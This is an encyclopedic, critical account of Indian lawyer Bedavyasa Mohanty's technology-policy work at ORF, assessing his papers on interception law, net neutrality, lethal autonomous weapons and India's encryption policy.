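# Bedavyasa Mohanty's career in technology policy

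## Legal training and work at the Observer Research Foundation, 2015 to 2019

Bedavyasa Mohanty is an Indian lawyer who researched technology policy at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, in the second half of the 2010s. In 2016 he wrote an early Indian policy paper on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Most of his other known work concerns privacy and encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the secret key can read it. He later earned a master's degree in law at the University of Michigan and worked on public policy at WhatsApp.

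Mohanty completed a BA LLB (Hons), a combined degree in arts and law, at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata in 2015. Before that, he interned at the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, and the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals over citizens' requests for government records. The fullest reliable source for these details is ORF's note in his encryption paper, *'Going Dark' in India* (2016). The Delhi centre was very new, and dates its own founding to 2013 in *The surveillance law landscape in India and the impact of Puttaswamy*. An anonymous blogger's repost of his staff profile, *Bedavyasa Mohanty is a Junior Fellow with ORF* (2017), also lists internships at two law firms, Trilegal and Karanjawala and Co. The repost is a weak source, though its other details match the ORF note.

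The weapons paper seems out of place in this record, but less so given the interests listed in the 2016 note, which range from the constitutionality of state surveillance to the philosophical justifications for war and the suspension of civil liberties. His earliest substantial piece is on a related subject, emergency powers.

### The argument against India's interception law

The Centre for Internet and Society published Mohanty's *The Constitutionality of Indian Surveillance Law* without a date. He last checked some of its web sources on 2 July 2014, so he probably wrote it as a student. It concerns two colonial statutes, the Telegraph Act of 1885 and the Indian Post Office Act of 1898, which let officials intercept messages and letters. Mohanty concludes that the conditions on this power don't restrain anybody, and that the power is probably unconstitutional.

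Section 5(2) of the Telegraph Act sets a two-tier test for interception. First, there must be a "public emergency", or the interception must be in the interest of public safety. Second, the interception must aim to protect India's sovereignty and territorial integrity, state security, good relations with other countries or public order, or to stop people from inciting an offence. An officer authorised by the central or a state government decides whether both tiers are met, and no judge has to approve the order beforehand.

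The meaning of "public emergency" therefore matters a good deal, but the Act does not define it. Mohanty first rules out one obvious reading, that it means a formal proclamation of emergency under Article 352 of the Constitution. The phrase predates the drafting of the Constitution by more than sixty years, and governments have ordered interceptions when no proclamation was in force. Besides, if a proclamation were required, officials could invoke "public safety" instead, and the emergency condition would serve no purpose.

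He then turns to *Hukam Chand v. Union of India* (1976), in which the Supreme Court tried to define a public emergency as a situation that raises problems for public safety, sovereignty, public order and the other listed interests. Mohanty objects that this definition is circular, and his logic is sound. The emergency is supposed to exist before anyone asks whether public order is under threat. If a threat to public order already counts as an emergency, any case that passes the second tier also passes the first.

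Mohanty next draws on Lord Atkin's dissent in *Liversidge v. Anderson*, a British wartime detention case of 1942, for the principle that a conditional power becomes absolute when the statute gives the official no guidance on whether the condition holds. He finds support in *State of Madhya Pradesh v. Baldeo Prasad* (1961), in which India's Supreme Court held that a law is invalid if it does not require the authority to satisfy itself that the statutory conditions exist. Finally, he relies on Article 19 of the Constitution, which lists the only grounds on which the state may restrict free speech and omits public emergency.

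He had some history on his side too. In 1968 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, objected that an undefined term could not justify suspending fundamental rights, and it wanted any emergency to be apparent to a reasonable person. The government answered in parliament that the Act's expressions were "exactly those that are used in the Constitution". Mohanty points out that the Constitution neither uses nor defines "public emergency". (His chronology is shaky here. He dates the amendment under debate to 1981, but the debate he cites took place in August 1972.)

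*PUCL v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court's main ruling on telephone tapping, is a problem for his argument, though he cites it for other purposes. According to CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law, the court upheld section 5(2) and stressed that officials must respect the two tiers. The court also defined a public emergency, in a passage CYRILLA reproduces, as "a sudden condition or state of affairs affecting the people at large" that calls for immediate action. Mohanty nonetheless writes that no court had clearly defined the term. The definition is loose but provides some standard, and anyone challenging the section after *PUCL* had to explain why the court should reverse itself.

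The Article 19 step seems weaker still. The purposes in the second tier closely follow grounds on which Article 19 allows limits on speech, and an order must pass both tiers. The emergency condition is therefore an extra requirement for the state, and it hardly matters that Article 19 doesn't mention it. Some of his evidence also concerns censorship rather than interception. He calls India highly intrusive because of its requests to Google, 1,699 in 2011 and 2,529 in 2012, but those were requests to take content down. He is still right to object that an official of the same government that wants the wiretap also judges whether there is an emergency.

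Mohanty repeated that complaint in his 2016 encryption paper. Parliament replaced the Telegraph Act in December 2023. In *Communications Under Siege*, Arun compares this change with the government's promises to shed the colonial mindset. According to PRS India's *Rules and Regulations Review*, the Telecommunications Act of 2023 keeps the old wording, allowing interception on the occurrence of a public emergency or in the interest of public safety.

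### Joining ORF

Mohanty had joined ORF by August 2015, when it published his *Net Neutrality and Antitrust* and described him as a junior fellow. He held the same post in December 2016 and, if the anonymous repost is accurate, in April 2017. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published his *The Encryption Debate in India* on 30 May 2019, and the undated accompanying profile describes him as an associate fellow. He was promoted sometime in between.

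ORF says it aims to influence policy "for building a strong and prosperous India" and has the support of public figures, academics and business leaders. A 2017 article on the Indian news site NewsClick, *As Lethal Autonomous Weapons Loom Large, Experts Call for Human Intervention*, named the industrialist Dhirubhai Ambani as ORF's founder and Reliance Industries, Mukesh Ambani's company, as its funder at the time.

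Mohanty's unit at ORF appears under several names. ORF called it the Cyber and Media Initiative in 2015 and the Cyber Initiative in 2016. Its head was Arun Mohan Sukumar, also a lawyer, who later wrote *Midnight's Machines*, a political history of technology in India. Sukumar ran ORF's "Technology Initiative" from 2015 to 2019, according to Founding Fuel's *Arun Mohan Sukumar*, and headed its "Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative", according to the World Economic Forum's *A glimpse into the future of the digital economy*. These are almost certainly one team whose name changed over time.

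### Net neutrality

The August 2015 brief was about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, which was widely debated in India at the time. India's telecom regulator, TRAI, had asked for public comments that spring, and within a month a million users had pledged support for neutrality rules. Mohanty took the principle as more or less settled and asked whether TRAI should enforce it with rules set in advance, or the Competition Commission of India should enforce it under antitrust law after a violation.

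The commission could act under two sections of the Competition Act. Section 3(4) prohibits agreements between firms at different stages of a supply chain if they harm competition. Mohanty thought this could cover Airtel's "One Touch Internet", which gave users free access to the sites of partners such as Facebook and charged them for visiting others. Section 4 prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position, for instance by denying other companies access to a market. He also saw advantages in acting only after a violation. Regulators would bear no costs until then, and the commission would have to measure actual harm to consumers. A blanket ban would also prohibit ties between content companies and internet providers that merely make delivery more efficient.

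Mohanty acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. A customer can buy a mobile connection from the big providers almost anywhere in India, so the relevant market is probably the whole country. A provider that dominates one region could then argue that it isn't dominant, and discriminate freely. Startups, which net neutrality is meant to protect, would have to fight long and expensive cases.

The brief doesn't fully settle whether regulators should act before or after violations. Midway through, Mohanty suggests that enforcement after the fact may be necessary, but by the end he writes that neutrality requires proactive measures to prevent violations. He leaves the choice of regulator open. Contrary to his earlier suggestion, India adopted rules in advance. In *Fleeting neutrality*, Seth argues that the rules' bans on paid priority and on zero rating (letting users reach chosen services without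 paying for the data) cause economic inefficiency. Mohanty had a similar worry about blanket prohibitions, but Seth's argument doesn't show that case-by-case antitrust would have worked better.

Both early pieces appear in *Bedavyasa Mohanty*, an undated contributor profile on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security. It describes him as a junior fellow who had already written on net neutrality, so it dates from August 2015 or later. It also credits him with work in *The Wire* and the *Economic Times*. No Lawfare article by him is known.

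### CyFy, Digital Debates and the 2017 weapons panel

ORF's public venue for this work was CyFy, its annual conference on technology, security and society, which brought together officials, companies and researchers. Digital Debates, the journal published with the conference, printed some of the same arguments. Lawfare's *Samir Saran* identifies Saran, an ORF vice president, as chair of the conference and editor of the journal. In his editor's note to *Digital Debates 2018*, by Sinha, Khairy and colleagues, Saran described the journal as a chronicle of current thinking and dialogue.

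Mohanty worked on the journal for at least two years. He and Sukumar were both on the editorial teams of *Digital Debates 2016*, by Segal, Seger and colleagues, and *Digital Debates 2017*, by Andersdotter, Slack and colleagues. Mohanty wrote no article in either issue. He had left the team by 2018 and was also absent from the team for *Digital Debates*, by Pahwa, Kift and colleagues (2019), which Sukumar edited with Saran. Mohanty and Sukumar therefore worked together directly, but no known paper carries both their names, and there is no good reason to read either man's views into the other's work.

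Mohanty's documented co-author at ORF was Madhulika Srikumar, who was on the 2017 editorial team with him. In August 2017 they published *Hitting Refresh*, on mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one state asks another for evidence in a criminal case. India had 39 of these treaties when Elmokadem and Naidu compared their texts for the Centre for Internet and Society.

On 3 October 2017, CyFy held a session on autonomous weapons called "Command and CTRL". Its title echoes Mohanty's paper from the year before, but he does not seem to have spoken. NewsClick's report lists three panellists: Sukumar, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and John Mallery, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jeremy England, who ran the Red Cross committee's Delhi office, introduced them. Mohanty may have helped plan the session, given its title and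 his job, but this is a guess.

The panel was well timed, ahead of the first meeting of a UN group of governmental experts on these weapons. States had agreed in 2016 to set up the group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. The meeting had been postponed from August to November 2017, with an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, as chair. NewsClick describes all three panellists as former representatives to the group, which can't be right because it had not yet met. In Sukumar's case, the reporter may have confused it with another UN expert group, on the conduct of states in cyberspace, which he had served as a legal expert.

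According to NewsClick, the panel agreed that human control and accountability were the crucial issue, but Davison and Mallery framed the problem differently. Davison held that legal obligations rest on people and cannot be transferred to a machine. He argued that someone who activates a weapon without being able to predict what it will do cannot properly judge whether it will hit soldiers or civilians. Mallery called the distinction between machine and human "a red herring". He argued that the important thing was correct operation by whoever or whatever is in charge, and that systems fail when they meet conditions their designers did not assume. A sufficiently reliable weapon might satisfy Mallery without resolving Davison's legal objection. However, Mallery expected errors to grow as the technology spread to actors unwilling to do the hard engineering.

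Sukumar called the UN group a "great start", but he expected an international legal regime to emerge only after a "scary" event involving the weapons.

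## The 2016 paper on India and autonomous weapons

ORF published Mohanty's short brief *Command and Ctrl* on 25 May 2016, sixteen months before the CyFy panel with a similar title. The author note in ORF's PDF edition gives his research focus as cyber security and encryption, with no mention of weapons. Mohanty argues that governments can't stop the development of lethal autonomous weapons but can control their use. He therefore argues that India should help write the rules on use while developing the weapons itself and importing the technology it lacks.

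### The case for regulating use

Mohanty begins with the lack of an agreed definition. The US Defense Department counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", even if a supervisor can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous if it has autonomy in its "critical functions", which are selecting a target (including searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. Mohanty calls the Red Cross definition more expansive. It is more detailed, but it's hard to think of a weapon that it covers and the American one leaves out.

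Mohanty thinks that the search for an all-inclusive definition has backfired. Autonomous weapons rely on machine learning, which has many civilian uses, and limits on research would hold those back too. The technology also develops in small steps, so it is hard to tell which step has a military use. International rules take years to negotiate, while computing power, he argues, grows exponentially. He relies here on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's broader claim that all technological progress is exponential. He concludes that policymakers should regulate how the weapons are used and leave their development alone.

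The argument about speed doesn't support this conclusion. States negotiate rules on use just as slowly, so a technology that develops too fast for one kind of rule will develop too fast for the other. His point about civilian research is better, but a treaty can ban a weapon without banning the technology inside it. Pradhan (2025), in *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), gives the example of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits those weapons but not lasers in general.

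Mohanty could reply that a blinding laser is a recognisable device, while autonomy may be a matter of software. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues similarly in its November 2025 proposal, *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, that AI is so common in civilian life that outsiders would struggle to monitor military development, and that nobody has yet tested the proposed methods of verification. The difficulty of verification is probably the best reason for Mohanty's position, though he only touches on it when he mentions the secrecy around these weapons.

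He also wants policymakers to focus on lethality rather than autonomy, since armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which has been on its ships since 1978, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself. The German army's Mantis uses six 35 mm guns to shoot down projectiles close to a base. Both defend against objects, and Mohanty suggests they perhaps don't need international attention. He worries about weapons with assault roles, and about systems "designed to evaluate" lethality, a phrase he doesn't explain.

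This line is hard to apply. Mohanty illustrates the move towards assault roles with the ACTUV, an American unmanned vessel then in sea trials, but its main task was to track submarines, not attack them. Reddy (2016), in *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, has a more useful example, the SGR-1 sentry robot in Korea's Demilitarized Zone. Reddy counts it as defensive because it stays in one place, but it could hunt for targets if it were made mobile, which would not take a major technical advance. A weapon aimed at an object can also easily kill people, such as a submarine's crew.

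### The weapons under Additional Protocol I

Mohanty's legal analysis uses Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty is part of international humanitarian law, which governs weapons and the conduct of fighting. He asks whether autonomous weapons are illegal in themselves and, if not, whether soldiers could use them legally.

Article 35 prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, or widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. An autonomous weapon that fires ordinary munitions doesn't obviously do either, and Mohanty thinks it can comply if its designers set its parameters carefully. He also reads Article 35 as a ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, but that rule is in Article 51(4). It covers weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", and is harder to meet for a machine that can't tell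 a soldier from a farmer. His conclusion is probably still right, since even that machine could attack a warship on the open sea, but he should have made that argument.

Mohanty is more concerned about the rules on conduct. Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, and Article 51(4)(a) prohibits attacks that have no specific military target. He doubts that a weapon programmed to react to perceived threats will always comply. Article 57(2)(b) also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. He objects that people will find it difficult to intervene once an autonomous weapon has released its payload.

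The same is true of an artillery shell, which nobody can call back. The special problem with an autonomous weapon comes before release, when there may be no person watching who could notice a mistake. Mohanty also says very little about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Reddy treats it as one of three central legal issues, along with distinction and the review of new weapons. It may be the hardest of the three for a machine, because it requires judging how many civilian lives a military gain is worth.

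Mohanty misreads Article 58(a) as making the attacker responsible for removing civilians from an area before engaging the enemy. The provision requires the parties to a conflict to try, "to the maximum extent feasible", to remove civilians "under their control" from the vicinity of military objectives. When an army attacks a city, the defender normally controls the civilians. *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, an article in the Red Cross's journal, accordingly treats Article 58 as the source of the defender's obligations. Attackers have their own duties under Article 57, such as verifying targets and giving advance warning where circumstances permit, and Queguiner, in the same journal, stresses that both sides must take precautions. Mohanty's mistake makes autonomous weapons look somewhat harder to use lawfully than they are.

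More seriously, Mohanty never mentions that India is not a party to Protocol I, even though the paper is about what India should do. Reddy points this out, and The Wire has also described India's continued resistance to the Additional Protocols. Basic rules such as distinction bind India anyway as customary law, but the Article 36 duty to review new weapons may not. Reddy thinks it would be difficult to argue that this duty has become customary, because few states carry it out.

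Mohanty expects legality to depend on the battlefield. Because there are few civilians at sea or in the air, he thinks the use of autonomous weapons there "can be unrestrained", and that fast future threats may make them essential. He thinks they may break the law in cities and in most wars on land. The contrast is reasonable, but "unrestrained" goes too far, since merchant ships and airliners also use the sea and air. The Takshashila Institution recommends clear human oversight of all lethal action at sea. In the air, it wants an operator's confirmation when a commander might hold fire to avoid escalation.

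### Whether rules on use are enough

Mohanty then concedes that once a country has developed these weapons, it may be difficult to restrict them to certain branches of the military or certain battlefields. This is awkward because he has just argued that their legality depends on the battlefield. A navy could buy an autonomous weapon for the open sea, and an army could later use a version of it in a city. If rules on use can't prevent this, the obvious alternative is to intervene during development, which he has already ruled out.

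He proposes new international norms for autonomous weapons, with a "comprehensive and future-proof" definition of meaningful human control. This is a proposed requirement that people keep real control over a weapon's use of force, but there is still no agreed definition of it. An operator can stop an attack only if engineers have built in a way to do so, with enough time and information to decide. A serious rule on human control would therefore have to cover a weapon's design as well as its use.

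Article 36 of Protocol I already applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. It obliges states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". It doesn't restrict civilian research, and states can apply it without defining autonomy. Mohanty cites the article just before his concession but doesn't seem to notice that it weakens his thesis.

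Carnegie published Reddy's paper on 22 June 2016, four weeks after Mohanty's. Reddy agrees that India should develop autonomous weapons, and opposes a pre-emptive ban, partly because the major powers would probably ignore it. China, India, Russia and the United States all stayed out of the Ottawa Treaty against landmines. But Reddy wants international rules on development, use and trade, and wants India to adopt domestic rules without waiting for a treaty. Reddy also asks who is liable when a machine wrongly kills a civilian, and calls it highly unethical to deploy these weapons along borders before settling that. On liability, Mohanty says only that human control would leave some responsibility with states.

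Reddy's approach is better because it gives governments a chance to deal with a bad weapon before anyone fires it. It is hard to enforce, since a government can hide its research, but rules on use aren't obviously easier to enforce, because outsiders may have no way to tell after a strike whether a person or a machine chose the target.

Militaries divide an attack into steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Near the end of the paper, Mohanty cites a *Wall Street Journal* article by Werner Dahm and notes that engagement may take the least time, so armies would gain little by automating it and would leave it to people for now. He thinks this would make the law much simpler, and still wants India to automate targeting and surveillance. He is too optimistic, because a person with only a few seconds to approve a target picked by software may just trust the software. The Takshashila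 Institution points out that when a definition covers only fully autonomous engagement, states can treat everything below that threshold as acceptable.

### Pakistan, China and nuclear weapons

India has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan, and Mohanty fears that autonomous weapons would help Pakistan close the gap. He expects Pakistan to get them from China, which he says has a significant head start. For India to keep up, he wants its Defence Research and Development Organisation to work with technology companies such as Infosys and Tata Technologies. He also wants India to import from the United States, its "natural strategic ally" in this field. A 2012 defence technology initiative had given the two countries a starting point, and a bill then before the US Congress would have relaxed export controls for India.

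Mohanty wants an international regime that permits transfers of the key technologies, because export controls hold India back, but he also fears transfers from China to Pakistan. These aims conflict, since a permissive regime would make transfers to Pakistan easier too. Reddy prefers controls on trade, mainly to keep the weapons away from insurgents and terrorists, and hopes that India can avoid being subject to those controls.

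Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons at a CCW meeting in April 2016, a month before Mohanty's paper, calling them "by nature unethical". Mohanty doesn't mention this, but Reddy does and warns against taking it at face value, because Pakistan once called for a nuclear-free South Asia while developing nuclear weapons. Pakistan has kept to its position since. Sahar Khan, an independent analyst, describes the country in APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026) as one of the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits.

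She also describes how Pakistan's armed forces are working with the technology. The air force has set up AI research centres, and Pakistan has used Turkish TB2 and Chinese CH-4 drones. In February 2026 the air force completed an exercise called Golden Eagle, which combined crewed aircraft with strike drones and loitering munitions, weapons that can wait near a target area before attacking.

Mohanty's forecast looks partly right. Pakistan has acquired Chinese drones, and Khan thinks Pakistan's army is investing in AI primarily to counter India's growing technological advantage, which is close to the motive Mohanty expected. But a drone without a pilot isn't necessarily autonomous, and Khan's account doesn't show that China has supplied a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Pakistan's support for a treaty doesn't prove much about its restraint either, because a state with fewer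 resources has good reason to want limits on an arms race it expects to lose.

Mohanty doesn't analyse nuclear stability, although India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. He mentions such weapons only in a historical remark in the introduction. (ORF's web page for the paper has the tags "Nuclear", "North Korea" and "SLBM", which stands for submarine-launched ballistic missile, but they don't match its contents.) This gap matters because, as Khan argues in her APLN commentary, AI can affect nuclear decisions without being part of nuclear command. If better surveillance lets one side track the other's missile units, leaders may feel pressure to act first in a crisis, and automated defences leave less time to check a false alarm. Mohanty recommends automating surveillance and targeting, but doesn't consider that India's success in doing so might make Pakistan quicker to escalate.

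He also does not analyse escalation between India and China, though his paper describes China as a rising military power and a likely supplier to Pakistan. The Indian military think tank CLAWS has since addressed that subject in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2026).

### India's position at the CCW

Mohanty thought India's diplomats were hedging. They had asked the CCW not to let the technology gap between states widen, had warned against using autonomous weapons on the assumption that fewer people would die, and wanted more discussion of terms such as meaningful human control. He considered this approach sound in the short term but perhaps unsustainable, because talks would not slow development. His citation is probably off by a year, since he dates India's statement to 17 April 2016, two days after that year's meeting ended, and links to a file with 2015 in its name. His description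 is still fair, because Reddy quotes similar language on the technology gap and casualties from a statement of 11 April 2016.

India soon gained more influence over the talks by chairing the CCW expert group in 2017 and 2018. Reddy (2017), in *India Has an Opportunity to Shape the Future of War*, saw this as a chance for India to lead the global debate. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force. The principles are not a treaty, but in May 2025 Pradhan called them a notable exception to a general lack of consensus. The group was also drafting a "rolling text" for a possible framework at that time.

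According to Pradhan, India regards legally binding rules as premature and prefers a voluntary political declaration based on the 2019 principles. It also opposes moving the talks out of the CCW. Some of its reasons resemble Mohanty's arguments that the technology has civilian uses and that the law should focus on a weapon's effects. But Mohanty wanted specialised norms under international law because he thought existing law left gaps, while Pradhan thinks India leans towards the view that existing law is enough. Nothing suggests that Mohanty's paper influenced the government.

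India's policy on development has been closer to Mohanty's advice, though some of the work began earlier. Reddy notes that the Defence Research and Development Organisation confirmed in 2013 that it was working on "robotic soldiers". Its chairman expected them to be ready around 2023, but Reddy advised treating that date with caution. In 2019 India created a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency. Khan's APLN commentary describes automated air defence, AI-assisted surveillance and tests with loitering munitions.

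India's diplomatic position had barely moved by 2026. The Takshashila Institution described it in November 2025 as "on the fence", and Khan wrote a few months later that India still resisted categorical bans and preferred flexible, non-binding norms. Pradhan thought the question might go to a vote in the UN General Assembly after the expert group's mandate ends in 2026, and she saw a possible majority there for legal prohibitions and restrictions. She expected any resulting treaty to have limited effect, because the main users of a weapon tend to stay out of such agreements, but she warned that India could lose its say in the rules or its access to the technology.

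### "Lethal Autonomous Dragon"

ORF's website also lists a piece called "Lethal Autonomous Dragon: China's approach to artificial intelligence weapons". Judging by the entries around it, it dates from late 2017 or early 2018. Mohanty could well have written it, given his earlier paper, but the list names no author, and he wasn't ORF's only writer on military AI. Bommakanti (2020) covered similar ground for ORF in *A.I. in the Chinese Military*. *Command and Ctrl* is therefore the only work on military or nuclear AI known to carry Mohanty's name.

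## Encryption and police access to data, 2016 and 2017

ORF published Mohanty's paper *'Going Dark' in India* in December 2016. "Going dark" refers to the police complaint that encryption stops them from reading suspects' messages even when they have legal authority. Mohanty accepted that investigators need access to some data, but thought India would lose more than it gained by weakening encryption.

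Mohanty criticized the Draft National Encryption Policy, which the Indian government released in September 2015 and withdrew almost immediately. The Centre for Internet and Society called the policy "comically short-lived" and saw its withdrawal as a public relations exercise before Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Silicon Valley. The government promised a second draft, which Mohanty hoped to improve.

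### The draft policy's three routes to data

Mohanty identified three ways the 2015 draft would have given the government access. First, every service provider, Indian or foreign, would have needed an agreement with the government to operate in India. Officials never explained what these agreements would contain, but he presumed they would amount to a backdoor, a deliberate way around the encryption, like the special access BlackBerry had already granted. Second, providers would have had to hand over working copies of their software and hardware. Third, businesses and citizens would have had to keep readable (plaintext) copies of their encrypted messages for 90 days. He thought this rule was meant for end-to-end encryption, which leaves a company with nothing useful to give the police because only the sender and recipient can read a message.

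He believed the working copies would probably let the government decrypt anything protected by symmetric encryption, in which one key both scrambles and unscrambles a message. This is wrong for a well-designed cipher. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn how a cipher works, so they make its security depend entirely on the key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. The design of AES, the most common modern cipher, is public. A government with a copy of a messaging app could generate its own keys, but it wouldn't have the keys generated on other people's phones. The copy would help only if the engineers had made a mistake, such as building the same key into every phone or generating predictable keys.

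The Centre for Internet and Society raised stronger objections to the draft. It argued that surrendering working copies would have exposed companies' trade secrets, and that the 90-day rule would have created stores of unencrypted data open to theft, in a country with no data breach law. It also doubted that any terrorist would obey a key disclosure law, so the burden would fall on businesses, journalists and whistleblowers.

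The government soon exempted WhatsApp and other mass-market products, which removed much of the draft's effect on ordinary users. But Mohanty wanted the second draft to cover these products, because he thought a good policy could both raise security standards and limit police access.

### The 90-day rule and self-incrimination

Article 20(3) of the Constitution prohibits the state from compelling a person "accused of any offence" to be a witness against himself. Mohanty argued that this protection covers documents as well as speech, and that the plaintext of a person's messages is a document. Courts let the police take physical evidence such as handwriting and DNA samples, but he thought decrypted messages were different. He relied on *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), a Supreme Court case on narco-analysis, the questioning of suspects under drugs. The court protected a suspect's choice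 between silence and "offering substantive information", and held that powers of arrest and search can't justify forcing a person to reveal personal knowledge.

The argument has a serious gap. Article 20(3) protects people accused of crimes, but the 90-day rule would have applied to everyone who used the covered encryption, most of whom weren't accused of anything. Keeping a copy of an email isn't testimony, so the constitutional problem could arise only if the police later ordered an accused person to hand the copy over. The police might not even need such an order, because *M.P. Sharma v. Satish Chandra* (1954), which Mohanty cites on documents, also held that a search and seizure doesn't compel the owner to testify. *Selvi* doesn't help him much either, since whoever wrote a stored email did so freely before the police got involved.

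*Selvi* fits passwords better, because a password is something a person knows, but Indian courts have disagreed even about passwords. In *Virendra Khanna v. State of Karnataka* (2021), the Karnataka High Court held that making a suspect unlock a phone is closer to taking physical evidence than to compelling testimony. In *CBI v. Mahesh Kumar Sharma* (2022), a special court in Delhi held that investigators couldn't force an accused man to reveal his password, though they could use his fingerprint or face to open the device. Mohanty's reading of *Selvi* therefore has some judicial support, but on a different question from the one he discussed.

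He also argued that the government needs a statute, not just an executive policy, to demand decrypted messages. That is right in principle, but he cites section 69B of the Information Technology Act, which covers collecting data for cyber security. He overlooks section 69, which Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, in *Cross Border Data-Sharing and India*, identify as the basis for decryption orders. Officials already had a statutory power to order decryption, though not one to make the whole public keep plaintext.

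### Forward secrecy and key lengths

Forward secrecy limits the damage when somebody steals a key. Two computers agree on a fresh key for each session and delete it afterwards. In a common method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, they start with two public numbers, a large prime p and a base g. One computer picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder for g^(ab), from which they make the session key. An eavesdropper sees both numbers sent but has to recover a or b to get the key, which is extremely hard if p is large enough. A website's long-term key only proves its identity, so a thief who steals it later still can't read recorded conversations.

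Mohanty objected, correctly, that a universal decryption key for the government would undo this protection. Somebody would have to store the session keys or encrypt a copy of each one with the government's key, and a single leak would then expose years of old conversations. The 90-day rule has a similar flaw, which he doesn't mention. Deleting the keys achieves little if the plaintext is still on the sender's computer.

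His remedy was to require mass-market services to use SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic. That alone would not have guaranteed forward secrecy, because the versions in use in 2016 supported it but also allowed an older method of exchanging keys without it. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed the older method.

India's limit on key lengths was easier for him to criticize. Internet providers' licences had barred them from using symmetric keys longer than 40 bits unless the government approved and received the decryption keys. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer making a billion guesses a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. At 128 bits there are about 3.4 × 10^38, and the same computer would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

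Mohanty reports that a newer unified licence dropped the 40-bit limit, kept a ban on bulk encryption and left the permitted strength unclear. But later in the same paper he writes that Indian law still seems to prescribe 40 bits. He wanted 256-bit encryption for all government communications and critical infrastructure, with no limit on the encryption companies use to communicate with consumers. The 256-bit standard is sensible, but 128-bit keys are already too long to guess, so attackers are more likely to steal them or look for faults in the software.

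### Registration, warrants and "cryptographic envelopes"

Mohanty also recommended devices that are secure by default, since most people never change their settings. For staff who handle sensitive data, he suggested RSA SecurID, a token that generates a new login code every 60 seconds. The token protects logins rather than stored files, and it had already failed once, when attackers broke into RSA in 2011 and stole information about the tokens.

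His plan would require every encryption vendor to register with the government and provide its address, a product description, the strength of the encryption and a contact for the police. Vendors wouldn't have to sign an agreement or change their source code, and registration would take effect automatically if officials didn't reply within 30 days. The plan is far milder than the 2015 draft, but it would cover a huge number of companies because so much software uses encryption.

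Mohanty argued that a judicial magistrate should approve every decryption request because people encrypt information they consider sensitive. But he also notes that Gmail and the iPhone encrypt data by default, so encryption reveals little about what the user wanted to protect. The complaint in his earlier work on surveillance, that officials approve each other's wiretaps, is a better reason to require a judge.

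His last proposal, "cryptographic envelopes", is hard to reconcile with the others. He took it from a 2016 Lawfare article by Matt Tait. The manufacturer would lock a phone's decryption key with a law enforcement agency's public key, then lock the result with its own public key. The manufacturer would have to open the outer envelope and the agency the inner one, so neither could read the phone alone. A judge would check that the request was legal, and the manufacturer would check whether it violated the user's privacy.

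The envelope scheme is better than giving one agency a master key, but it is still a backdoor. Mohanty rejects key escrow, the storing of spare keys for the police, because it centralises them, but the envelopes would make the manufacturer's and the agency's private keys extremely valuable. A thief with both could open every phone whose envelopes those keys unlock. He also cites Apple's warnings from its 2016 dispute with the FBI, when the company refused to write software to bypass the passcode on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that a way in, once created, would endanger all its devices and expose its employees to extortion, an objection that also applies to the envelopes.

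Mohanty is more convincing about India's dependence on foreign services. He argues that if strict rules drove these services out, Indian police would lose even the metadata that helps them now, such as records of who contacted whom. But he gives little evidence that a big company would leave. The Centre for Internet and Society had instead worried that the size of the Indian market would embolden the government to insist on backdoors. Mohanty also argues that intelligence agencies have a duty to protect domestic data from foreign spies, and that India, which isn't in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, needs strong encryption to do this.

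Some of his international evidence also soon became outdated. He had used the Trans-Pacific Partnership as a guide to American policy. This trade agreement limited governments' power to demand private keys from manufacturers, but the United States withdrew from it in January 2017.

### The 2017 privacy ruling

When Mohanty wrote the paper, the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether Indians had a constitutional right to privacy, and the Attorney General had argued that they did not. Mohanty considered the right "tenuous at best" and thought this made privacy arguments against decryption harder to use. This helps explain why he relied so heavily on arguments about self-incrimination, commerce and national security.

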